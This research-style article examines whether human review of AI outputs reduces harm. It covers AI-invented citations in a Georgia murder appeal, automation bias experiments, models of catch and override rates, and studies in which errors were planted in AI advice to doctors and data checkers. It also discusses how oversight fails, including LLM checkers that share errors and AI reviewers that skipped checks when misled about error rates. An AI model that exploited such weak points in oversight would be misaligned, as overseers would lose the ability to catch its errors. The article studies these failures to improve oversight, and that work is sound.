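# Does requiring human review before acting on AI outputs reduce harm?

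## What counts as human review of AI output, and where is it required?

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must check or approve the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone acts on it. The output might be a legal brief, a reading of a brain scan, a recommendation to refuse an insurance claim, or a command that a program is about to run on someone's computer. Courts, hospitals, government agencies and software companies have such rules. Many are recent and respond to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to write answers, drafts and code. The rules are based on the expectation that a person required to check the output will find the AI's mistakes in time. Psychologists and engineers were testing that expectation in cockpits and control rooms decades before LLMs existed.

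### From an AI draft to a judge's order

In December 2023 a Georgia court convicted Hannah Payne of murder and sentenced her to life in prison. She asked for a new trial, arguing that her lawyer had defended her badly. The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) records what happened to that request. The assistant district attorney on the case used AI software to draft the state's brief against a new trial. Some of the earlier cases that the software cited did not exist, and others did not support the point. Several people then had a chance to stop those citations:

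1. The prosecutor could have looked the cases up before filing the brief. She later acknowledged that she had not.
2. She also used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge to sign, and again checked nothing. Judges in many state courts commonly leave such drafting to lawyers, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) noted of an earlier case.
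3. The trial judge could have checked the draft before signing it in September 2025. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* compared the two versions: the draft ran to 37 pages and the signed order to 33, with the same number of citations in each.
4. The prosecutor filed a further brief on appeal. She afterwards withdrew nine of the authorities in it.
5. Payne's appellate lawyer could have looked up the other side's cases. He told the justices that he sometimes doesn't read all of them, and apologised.
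6. The justices did check. At oral argument in March 2026 the chief justice told the prosecutor that at least five cases in the order did not exist and at least five more did not support the point.

In May 2026 the court threw out the order, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. It did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, and its opinion doesn't show whether the trial judge would have ruled differently on a brief without the errors. The only identifiable harm is delay, for Payne and for the court. Berman (2026) reported in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that five weeks later Georgia's Court of Appeals found an invented case in another order that a lawyer had drafted and a judge had signed.

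### Verify, approve, abstain

People who call for a "human in the loop" may have quite different rules in mind.

Some rules tell people to verify AI output before relying on it, which means checking it against evidence that does not come from the AI that produced it. Asking the same chatbot whether its cases are real does not count, and neither does reading the brief closely. In an insurance dispute before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a retired judge serving as special master found a brief's authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and learned that some did not exist only when he looked them up. In Fulton County, Georgia, Judge Emadi's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) requires anyone who prepares a filing with AI to certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation exists and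 supports the proposition it follows. The order does not accept lack of time or technical skill as an excuse. Judges in Cherokee County now require a disclaimer on filings that used AI, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026), but a disclaimer by itself only warns readers, who still have to check the filing.

Other rules require approval, which is a person's permission for an AI system to take a proposed action, whether or not the person has verified anything. For example, a coding assistant may have to wait for the user to click "yes" before it deletes a folder. The judge's signature had much the same role in Payne's case. The draft order had no force until the judge signed it, and the judge did so without catching the invented cases.

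An abstention rule bars people from using or acting on certain AI outputs, even after review. A journal has such a rule if it forbids its peer reviewers to put a manuscript into a chatbot. The Georgia justices came close to one when they sent the case back and ruled that neither side's lawyers may draft the new order, however carefully they check it. But that ruling covers any draft by the lawyers, whether or not they used AI, and the same opinion notes that the court has no rule against attorneys using AI responsibly.

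These kinds of rule fail in different ways, so evidence that one works is weak evidence for the others. A duty to verify fails when people don't look things up. An approval step can work as designed, with a click recorded for every action, and still let every error through. An abstention rule doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot a mistake, but people lose whatever good the AI would have done, and the rule fails if they quietly use the tool anyway.

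Human review is different from monitoring after the fact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or change a single output before it does harm, from two slower activities. In systemic oversight, developers watch a system's results in aggregate, often over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, which is what a human review requirement calls for. The justices' discovery doesn't qualify because it came six months after the trial judge signed the order, when they could repair the damage but no longer prevent it.

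The phrase "human in the loop" is also ambiguous. Two executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that it can mean people who supervise a model's training or people who check its answers live. They would keep the live check for consequential decisions, such as a refund, but not where a chatbot only helps a customer find a form.

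### Where such rules exist

Some of the plainest requirements for human review come from courts. The Georgia Supreme Court's Rule 7, for example, makes lawyers responsible for checking that their filings are truthful and accurate. In medicine, most scan-reading software assists a radiologist, who still signs the report. For public benefits, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. California requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Scientific journals commonly hold authors responsible for any text an AI tool wrote for them. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, often have to ask the user's permission before they run a command, send a message or spend money. Across these fields, Article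 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Words for what goes wrong

Researchers have a small vocabulary for the ways in which checking fails.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it | A driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign |
| Complacency | Slack monitoring of a system that has usually worked | After a month of clean transcripts, a clerk stops playing back the audio |
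| Commission error | Acting on wrong AI advice | A pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the display reports a fire |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the AI did not flag it | A radiologist passes over a bleed that the software left unmarked |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer notices and stops | An editor who stops six of ten invented references has a catch rate of 60% |
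| Wrongful override | A reviewer's rejection or alteration of an AI output that was correct | A doctor dismisses an accurate warning about two drugs |

Automation bias and complacency overlap, and some researchers treat them as a single phenomenon. Catch rate and wrongful overrides should be considered together, because a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error but also rejects every correct answer.

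### Control rooms and cockpits

Much of this thinking comes from industries that automated early. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and left the operators to watch. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, and then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

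Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave several reasons to expect problems when people monitor automated systems. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice when the job is hardest. And if a plant installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would hold their attention, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Such a log is an early example of nominal review, which is review that is recorded as done but could not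 have changed the outcome.

Her argument is strongest for fast processes that somebody has to watch continuously. A legal citation doesn't change, and a lawyer with a database can look it up in minutes, so Payne's case needs some other explanation. One possible explanation comes from experiments in simulated cockpits, where people often didn't use evidence that the machine was wrong, even when it was right in front of them.

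Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the best known of these experiments, published in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator in which they tracked a target, followed a map and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

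Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, an omission error rate of about 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, a commission error rate of about 65%, even though the instruments on the same screen were correct.

Pilots made the same kind of mistake as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then said on a questionnaire that the display alone would not be enough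 to diagnose a fire.

In a follow-up that Skitka reports, her team told some of a new group of 144 students that they could verify the aid's instructions and told others that they must. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt produced a statistically detectable drop in commission errors, and neither did adding a second crew member. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. These early results are discouraging for any rule that amounts to an instruction to verify, although the participants were students working for course credit who had not signed anything under penalty of perjury.

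### Less harm than what?

Whether review reduces harm depends on what would happen otherwise. If a company adds a reviewer to an AI system that already acts by itself, the natural comparison is with the AI acting alone. If a hospital gives an AI tool to radiologists who used to read scans unaided, the natural comparison is with the radiologists working alone. A comparison with not using AI at all is broader, because it includes work that nobody would do by hand. For example, a benefits agency that uses software to search every file for fraud would search far fewer files without it. The agency would then find less fraud but also make fewer false accusations, and a study of how well caseworkers check the software's flags would not measure either effect.

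Even within one experiment, the answer can depend on whether people using an aid are compared with people alone or with the aid alone. Skitka's students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly with the aid and 83.68 without it, a clear gain of about five events. The aid was right on 88, so the students added less than one correct event compared with software that acted on its own advice.

The students caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, or nearly half, but they also mishandled about five of the 88 events that the aid had announced correctly, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Gaube and colleagues treat synergy, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, as the most demanding standard for oversight, above taking over when the AI fails and above detecting its errors. If the students met that standard at all, they did so by only two-thirds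 of an event.

The assessment of Payne's case also depends on the baseline. A prosecutor working without AI might misread a precedent but would be very unlikely to invent several, so AI with a negligent check did worse than no AI. The trial judge's approval seems to have made little difference to the citations compared with letting the AI draft take effect without review.

Scores like Skitka's also weight every event equally, but events rarely cause equal harm. If the six events that the aid failed to flag had been engine fires, the students without the aid, who missed about 3% of them, would have been the safer crew, even though they had the lowest total score.

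## When should review reduce harm in principle?

Whether review reduces the number of errors depends on three rates. Let q be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the catch rate, and f the wrongful override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer fixes every error they catch, the share of outputs that are wrong after review is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

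The first term counts the AI's errors that got past the reviewer, and the second counts errors that the reviewer introduced. Without review the share is simply q, so review reduces errors only when

qd > (1 − q)f

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. But if they also wrongly override 4% of the 950 correct decisions, they add 38 errors, and the total is 58, which is worse than no review. If they wrongly override only 1%, they add nine or ten, and about 30 errors remain. Review breaks even when reviewers add as many errors as they correct, which happens when they wrongly override 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2%.

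A 60% catch rate isn't enough to show that review is working. When the AI produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, review prevents more errors than it introduces only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. If the AI errs only 1% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 99 times as high, so a reviewer who catches 60% of errors can spoil only about 0.6% of the correct outputs.

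The two rates also tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, like a radar operator's job of telling aircraft from noise. Performance depends on how well reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones and on how much evidence they require before they object. Telling them to be more suspicious only lowers the amount of evidence they require, so they catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. To raise the catch rate without that side effect, reviewers need better evidence or more skill.

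### Unequal costs, time and delay

The example so far treats all errors alike. Let a missed error cost M and a wrongful override cost W, and let each review cost T in the reviewer's time and L in harm from the delay. Review then reduces total harm when

qdM > (1 − q)fW + T + L

Here is the same example with a missed error ten times as costly as a wrongful override, before counting time and delay:

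| Wrongful override rate | AI errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors | Total harm (one wrongful override = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 209.5 |
| 3.2% | 20 | 30 | 50 | 230 |
| 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 | 238 |

Review at a 4% override rate still produces more errors than no review, but it now cuts harm by more than half. The break-even override rate rises to about 32%. If a wrongful override were instead the error that did ten times as much harm, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.3%.

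Whether missing an error or wrongly overriding a correct output does more harm can depend on the output. When software reports that a brain scan is clear, a reviewer who misses an error may send home a patient with a bleed, while one who wrongly overrides the report only subjects a healthy patient to more tests. When the software reports a bleed, a reviewer who wrongly overrides it may send home a patient who has one.

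Review adds time and delay to every decision, including the 950 that the AI got right. At the 4% override rate, review saves 262 units of harm over 1,000 decisions. If the reviewer's time and the delay together add more than about a quarter of a unit of harm per decision, the organisation would do better without review. A ten-minute wait hardly matters for a refund but could matter a great deal for a suspected stroke.

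### Two checks are not always better than one

An organisation that is unhappy with a 60% catch rate might add a second reviewer who also catches 60%. Out of 50 errors, the first reviewer misses 20. If the second reviewer catches 60% of those, they stop 12 more and eight remain, so the two together catch 84%.

This calculation multiplies the two miss rates (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), which is only correct if the misses are independent. In other words, an error that fooled the first reviewer must be no more likely than any other to fool the second. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is

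m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Together they catch 72% of errors if the correlation is 0.5, but only 60% if it is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Correlation can also be negative, and two reviewers with opposite weaknesses could in theory catch everything. Correlation makes a larger proportional difference when checkers are more accurate. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they are not.

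Reviewers can share a blind spot with the AI and with each other. A doctor who learned from the same outdated guideline as the AI will think the AI's outdated advice is right. A doctor who reads only an AI's summary of a patient's record can't see that the summary left out an allergy, and neither can a second doctor who reads only that summary. Either could catch the omission by opening the record.

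Showing people the same material twice tests whether their misses are random or systematic. The share of targets they miss both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if the misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if they are systematic. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) used this test on volunteers who looked for a letter T among Ls on a plain background. Their misses were almost entirely random, so a second independent look would have caught most of them. But the displays were clear, and nobody had given the volunteers a wrong answer first.

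The case for review is harder to make when AI models check other AI models, because there is good evidence that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

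Using a checker from a different model family seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their judgements from their internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and a checker that differs more from the original model can be less accurate.

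### Checking takes effort

So far d has been fixed, but a person's catch rate depends on how hard they look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. A worker receives an AI draft that may contain one error. If the error is there, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and V minutes of checking will find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the first few minutes are the most productive. An error the worker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one the worker misses takes up c minutes of somebody's time later.

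A worker who knows the AI's error rate and wants to minimise total minutes will check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R). If the AI's error rate is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. Those values imply the following:

| AI error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
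|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

The catch rate falls sharply as the AI improves, although nobody in the model is lazy or mistaken. The number of escaped errors stays at 8.5 until the AI is good enough to use unchecked. Lijo writes that a better AI speeds up the work without reducing escaped errors. Making errors easier to find does reduce them, and halving κ would roughly halve them. The exact constancy of the 8.5 figure depends on the assumed search curve, and the model leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly override the AI.

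It also assumes that the worker cares about the 600 minutes. That loss often falls on someone else, so an employer has to pay the worker to stay vigilant. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why paying for accurate results stops working. If the AI errs 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors instead of none raises accuracy by three percentage points. If it errs 0.5% of the time, the same effort adds only 0.3 points, so the bonus for each correct result has to be about ten times as large to justify the effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, a company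 might even rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's work to passing it on unchecked. This switch can benefit the worker but harm the employer.

### What happens when reviewers think the AI is better than it is

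Lijo also ran an experiment with AI models as reviewers, so it tests the reasoning about effort but gives no direct evidence about human reviewers. Each reviewer was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and checked an AI-written brief with nine financial figures for three companies. It could look up lines in the companies' official filings, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600. A full check would therefore take 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

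When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they mostly made this calculation. At 2%, three in four checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every line, and from 10% upwards they all did.

Lijo then told reviewers that drafts had an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 30%. Of these 40 reviewers, 29 looked nothing up, whereas all 40 reviewers who knew the true rate looked something up. A wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the misinformed reviewers' briefs and in none of the others, so the catch rate fell from 100% to about 25%. Based on the time values in the instructions, the misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

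Reviewers who looked up the relevant line always corrected the error, so all the damage came from reviewers who didn't look. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified didn't help much. In the group that received it, 26 of 40 reviewers described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Not checking was the right decision given what Lijo had told them, since 3% is below the 4.5% break-even. The experiment is small and covers one model that was following explicit prices, but it shows how a false belief about the AI's reliability can lead reviewers not to check, without any change in their skill.

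### People miss rare things

Human reviewers are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

The effect seems to hold for experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. For each cancer missed in the clinic, at least one of the six found it in the laboratory.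 The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists did worse where they believed real patients were involved, so lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the difference.

False alarms, by contrast, fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be chance. This fits the wider evidence in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets does not consistently change. For review of AI output, that would mean reviewers catch fewer errors when errors are rare, but usually also override fewer correct outputs.

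Among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, the clinic's rates would mean about two more missed cancers and 69 fewer false alarms than the laboratory's. That trade does more harm than good if a missed cancer is worse than about 40 false alarms.

Inattention may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, keeping reviewers' attention on the task could help them catch more without making them more suspicious. Having two people search together is apparently not enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which doing so did not improve detection of rare targets.

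It isn't clear how strongly this applies to AI output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI gets more accurate, reviewers will miss more of the errors that remain. But the experiments used images, and Caruso and colleagues note that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect because they often tell people after every trial whether they were right. In legal work, skimming a brief for citations that look odd is much closer to searching for a rare target than looking up every citation is.

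### Better AI, worse review, less harm?

Harm can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose the AI in the first example improves from 50 errors per 1,000 decisions to 10, and reviewers relax from catching 60% to catching 40%. Missed errors still fall from 20 to 6. Even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether, only 10 errors would get through. But if the AI improves only to 40 errors and the reviewers relax just as much, 24 get through, which is more than before the AI improved.

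Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person with limited hours who reviews AI-produced projects. If the person judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI leads to less review per project and more successful projects overall. If the person overrates the AI, a better AI can reduce the number of successful projects, at least over some range.

The gain in the first case needs a caveat, because the model doesn't count any harm from failed projects. Suppose that setting up each project takes one unit of time, and compare a useless AI with one that succeeds 39% of the time by itself. In 100 units of time, the better AI raises the person's successes from about 32 to 42, but it also raises their failures from about 15 to 31. The extra failures are acceptable if each is a discarded draft, but much less so if each is a wrong diagnosis. *Flow-by-Flow* makes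 a similar point about volume. If AI triples the number of applications that an agency has to review, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

Finally, as an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule a correct output. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, with the help of an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. When the AI was confident, people were right less often than if they had simply followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

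In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used these responses to predict that reviewing every statement would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1% with GPT-4o, the AI in the original experiment, but lower it from 86.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. If people respond to the newer model as they did to GPT-4o, reviewing its answers would add errors, though there would still be fewer than with GPT-4o.

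## How often do people catch the AI errors put in front of them?

The worked examples above assumed that reviewers catch 60% of an AI's errors. Researchers usually measure the real figure by planting known errors in the material under review. In these experiments, people catch between about 20% and 90% of the planted errors, depending on who is checking, the kind of error and how hard it is to verify.

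### Radiologists given wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning.

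Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test on 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging cases as written reports, without the images, and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of these estimates were deliberately wrong.

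| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The last column slightly understates the catch rate, because a reader can reject the AI's suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. Dratsch's three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on correct AI output would not have learned which of them could catch an error.

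The senior residents did far better than even Dratsch's most experienced radiologists, possibly in part because they worked from written reports. The reports described the findings that contradicted the AI's estimate, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to find that evidence in the image. The senior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The junior residents' median fell only from 4 to 3.

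Both experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, so the drop combines the loss of helpful advice with the harm done by wrong advice. An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also describes, separates the two because the same people also read the images unaided. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error in the flight simulator, but these readers were professionals doing a task they do for a living. The study was small, and the researchers chose examinations with an unusually high number of AI errors.

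### Doctors who could ignore the AI

Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion on every image, but in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues let doctors choose whether to consult the AI. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

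The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average diagnostic scores of 73.3% for physicians whose LLM recommendations contained errors and 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence on each side and for sensible next steps, so they could lose points without missing the diagnosis. But the physicians whose recommendations contained errors also missed more diagnoses, with a correct first choice in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group.

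These averages include three cases in which both groups were given the same unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given planted errors averaged about 62% on the altered cases, on both the overall score and the first-choice diagnosis. That would mean they reached the right diagnosis more often than not despite the wrong advice, though some presumably never read it.

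Other medical experiments find that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. However, doctors may not defer to machines more than to human experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI.

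ChatGPT-4o is several generations old, but that matters less here than in a test of what AI can do, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer errors, but we don't know whether they would be easier or harder to spot than the ones the researchers wrote.

### Checking figures, essays and ratings

Outside medicine, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table was paired with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored answers for the last seven tables, four of which were paired with a wrong figure.

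The workers rejected 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they rejected only 31% of the figures that came from the right year and category but broke one of the rules about what counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Most workers (79%) also rejected a correct figure, though recognising that it was correct took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting.

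Catch rates for other written material fall in the same range. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, an experiment on AI-assisted student writing, 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors. The errors were invented citations, logical fallacies and conclusions the evidence didn't support. The four experimental groups averaged between 51% and 61%.

*EduPanel* (2026) is unusual in reporting how often reviewers objected to correct AI outputs as well as wrong ones. Experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings contained a planted error. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. Suppose every objection led to a change that either fixed a wrong rating or spoiled a correct one. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time, as it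 was in the experiment. If the AI erred 5% of the time, review would add errors, and it would reduce harm only if a missed error did several times as much harm as a spoiled rating.

### When people overruled the machine

Some of the best evidence that people can resist wrong advice comes from real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records. If the predicted risk of a child having to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. A glitch made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

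Screeners investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They dropped the other 43% of the mistaken cases, even though dropping each one required a supervisor's approval. The 43% includes more than caught errors, since screeners also dropped about a third of all marked cases.

The screeners did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners were evidently responding to real signs of trouble. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

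De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had information from the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct information even when the tool had miscounted it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether later recruits would do as well. Screeners may not have known that a score was wrong. They only had to form a view of the case from other evidence and act on it, which counts as verification here.

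*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance that specialists weren't copying from a chatbot's reports. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, two-thirds of the patients talked to PreA, a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with suggested diagnoses and tests. If specialists were copying from these reports, their notes about PreA patients should have looked different from their notes about other patients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance.

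Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output, but it is weaker evidence that they would have caught its errors. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. In the cases the researchers compared, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with PreA's about two-thirds of the time and rarely contradicted it, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Such an analysis cannot detect when a doctor copied a diagnosis they would have reached anyway. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial did not measure how often doctors caught them.

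Doctors can also be selective when they do use AI advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 patient scenarios, then revised them after seeing AI recommendations. Their adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and they often accepted only some of the suggestions. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of scenarios and dropped a required diagnostic test in 3.5%. In a software incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change.

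### What moves the catch rate

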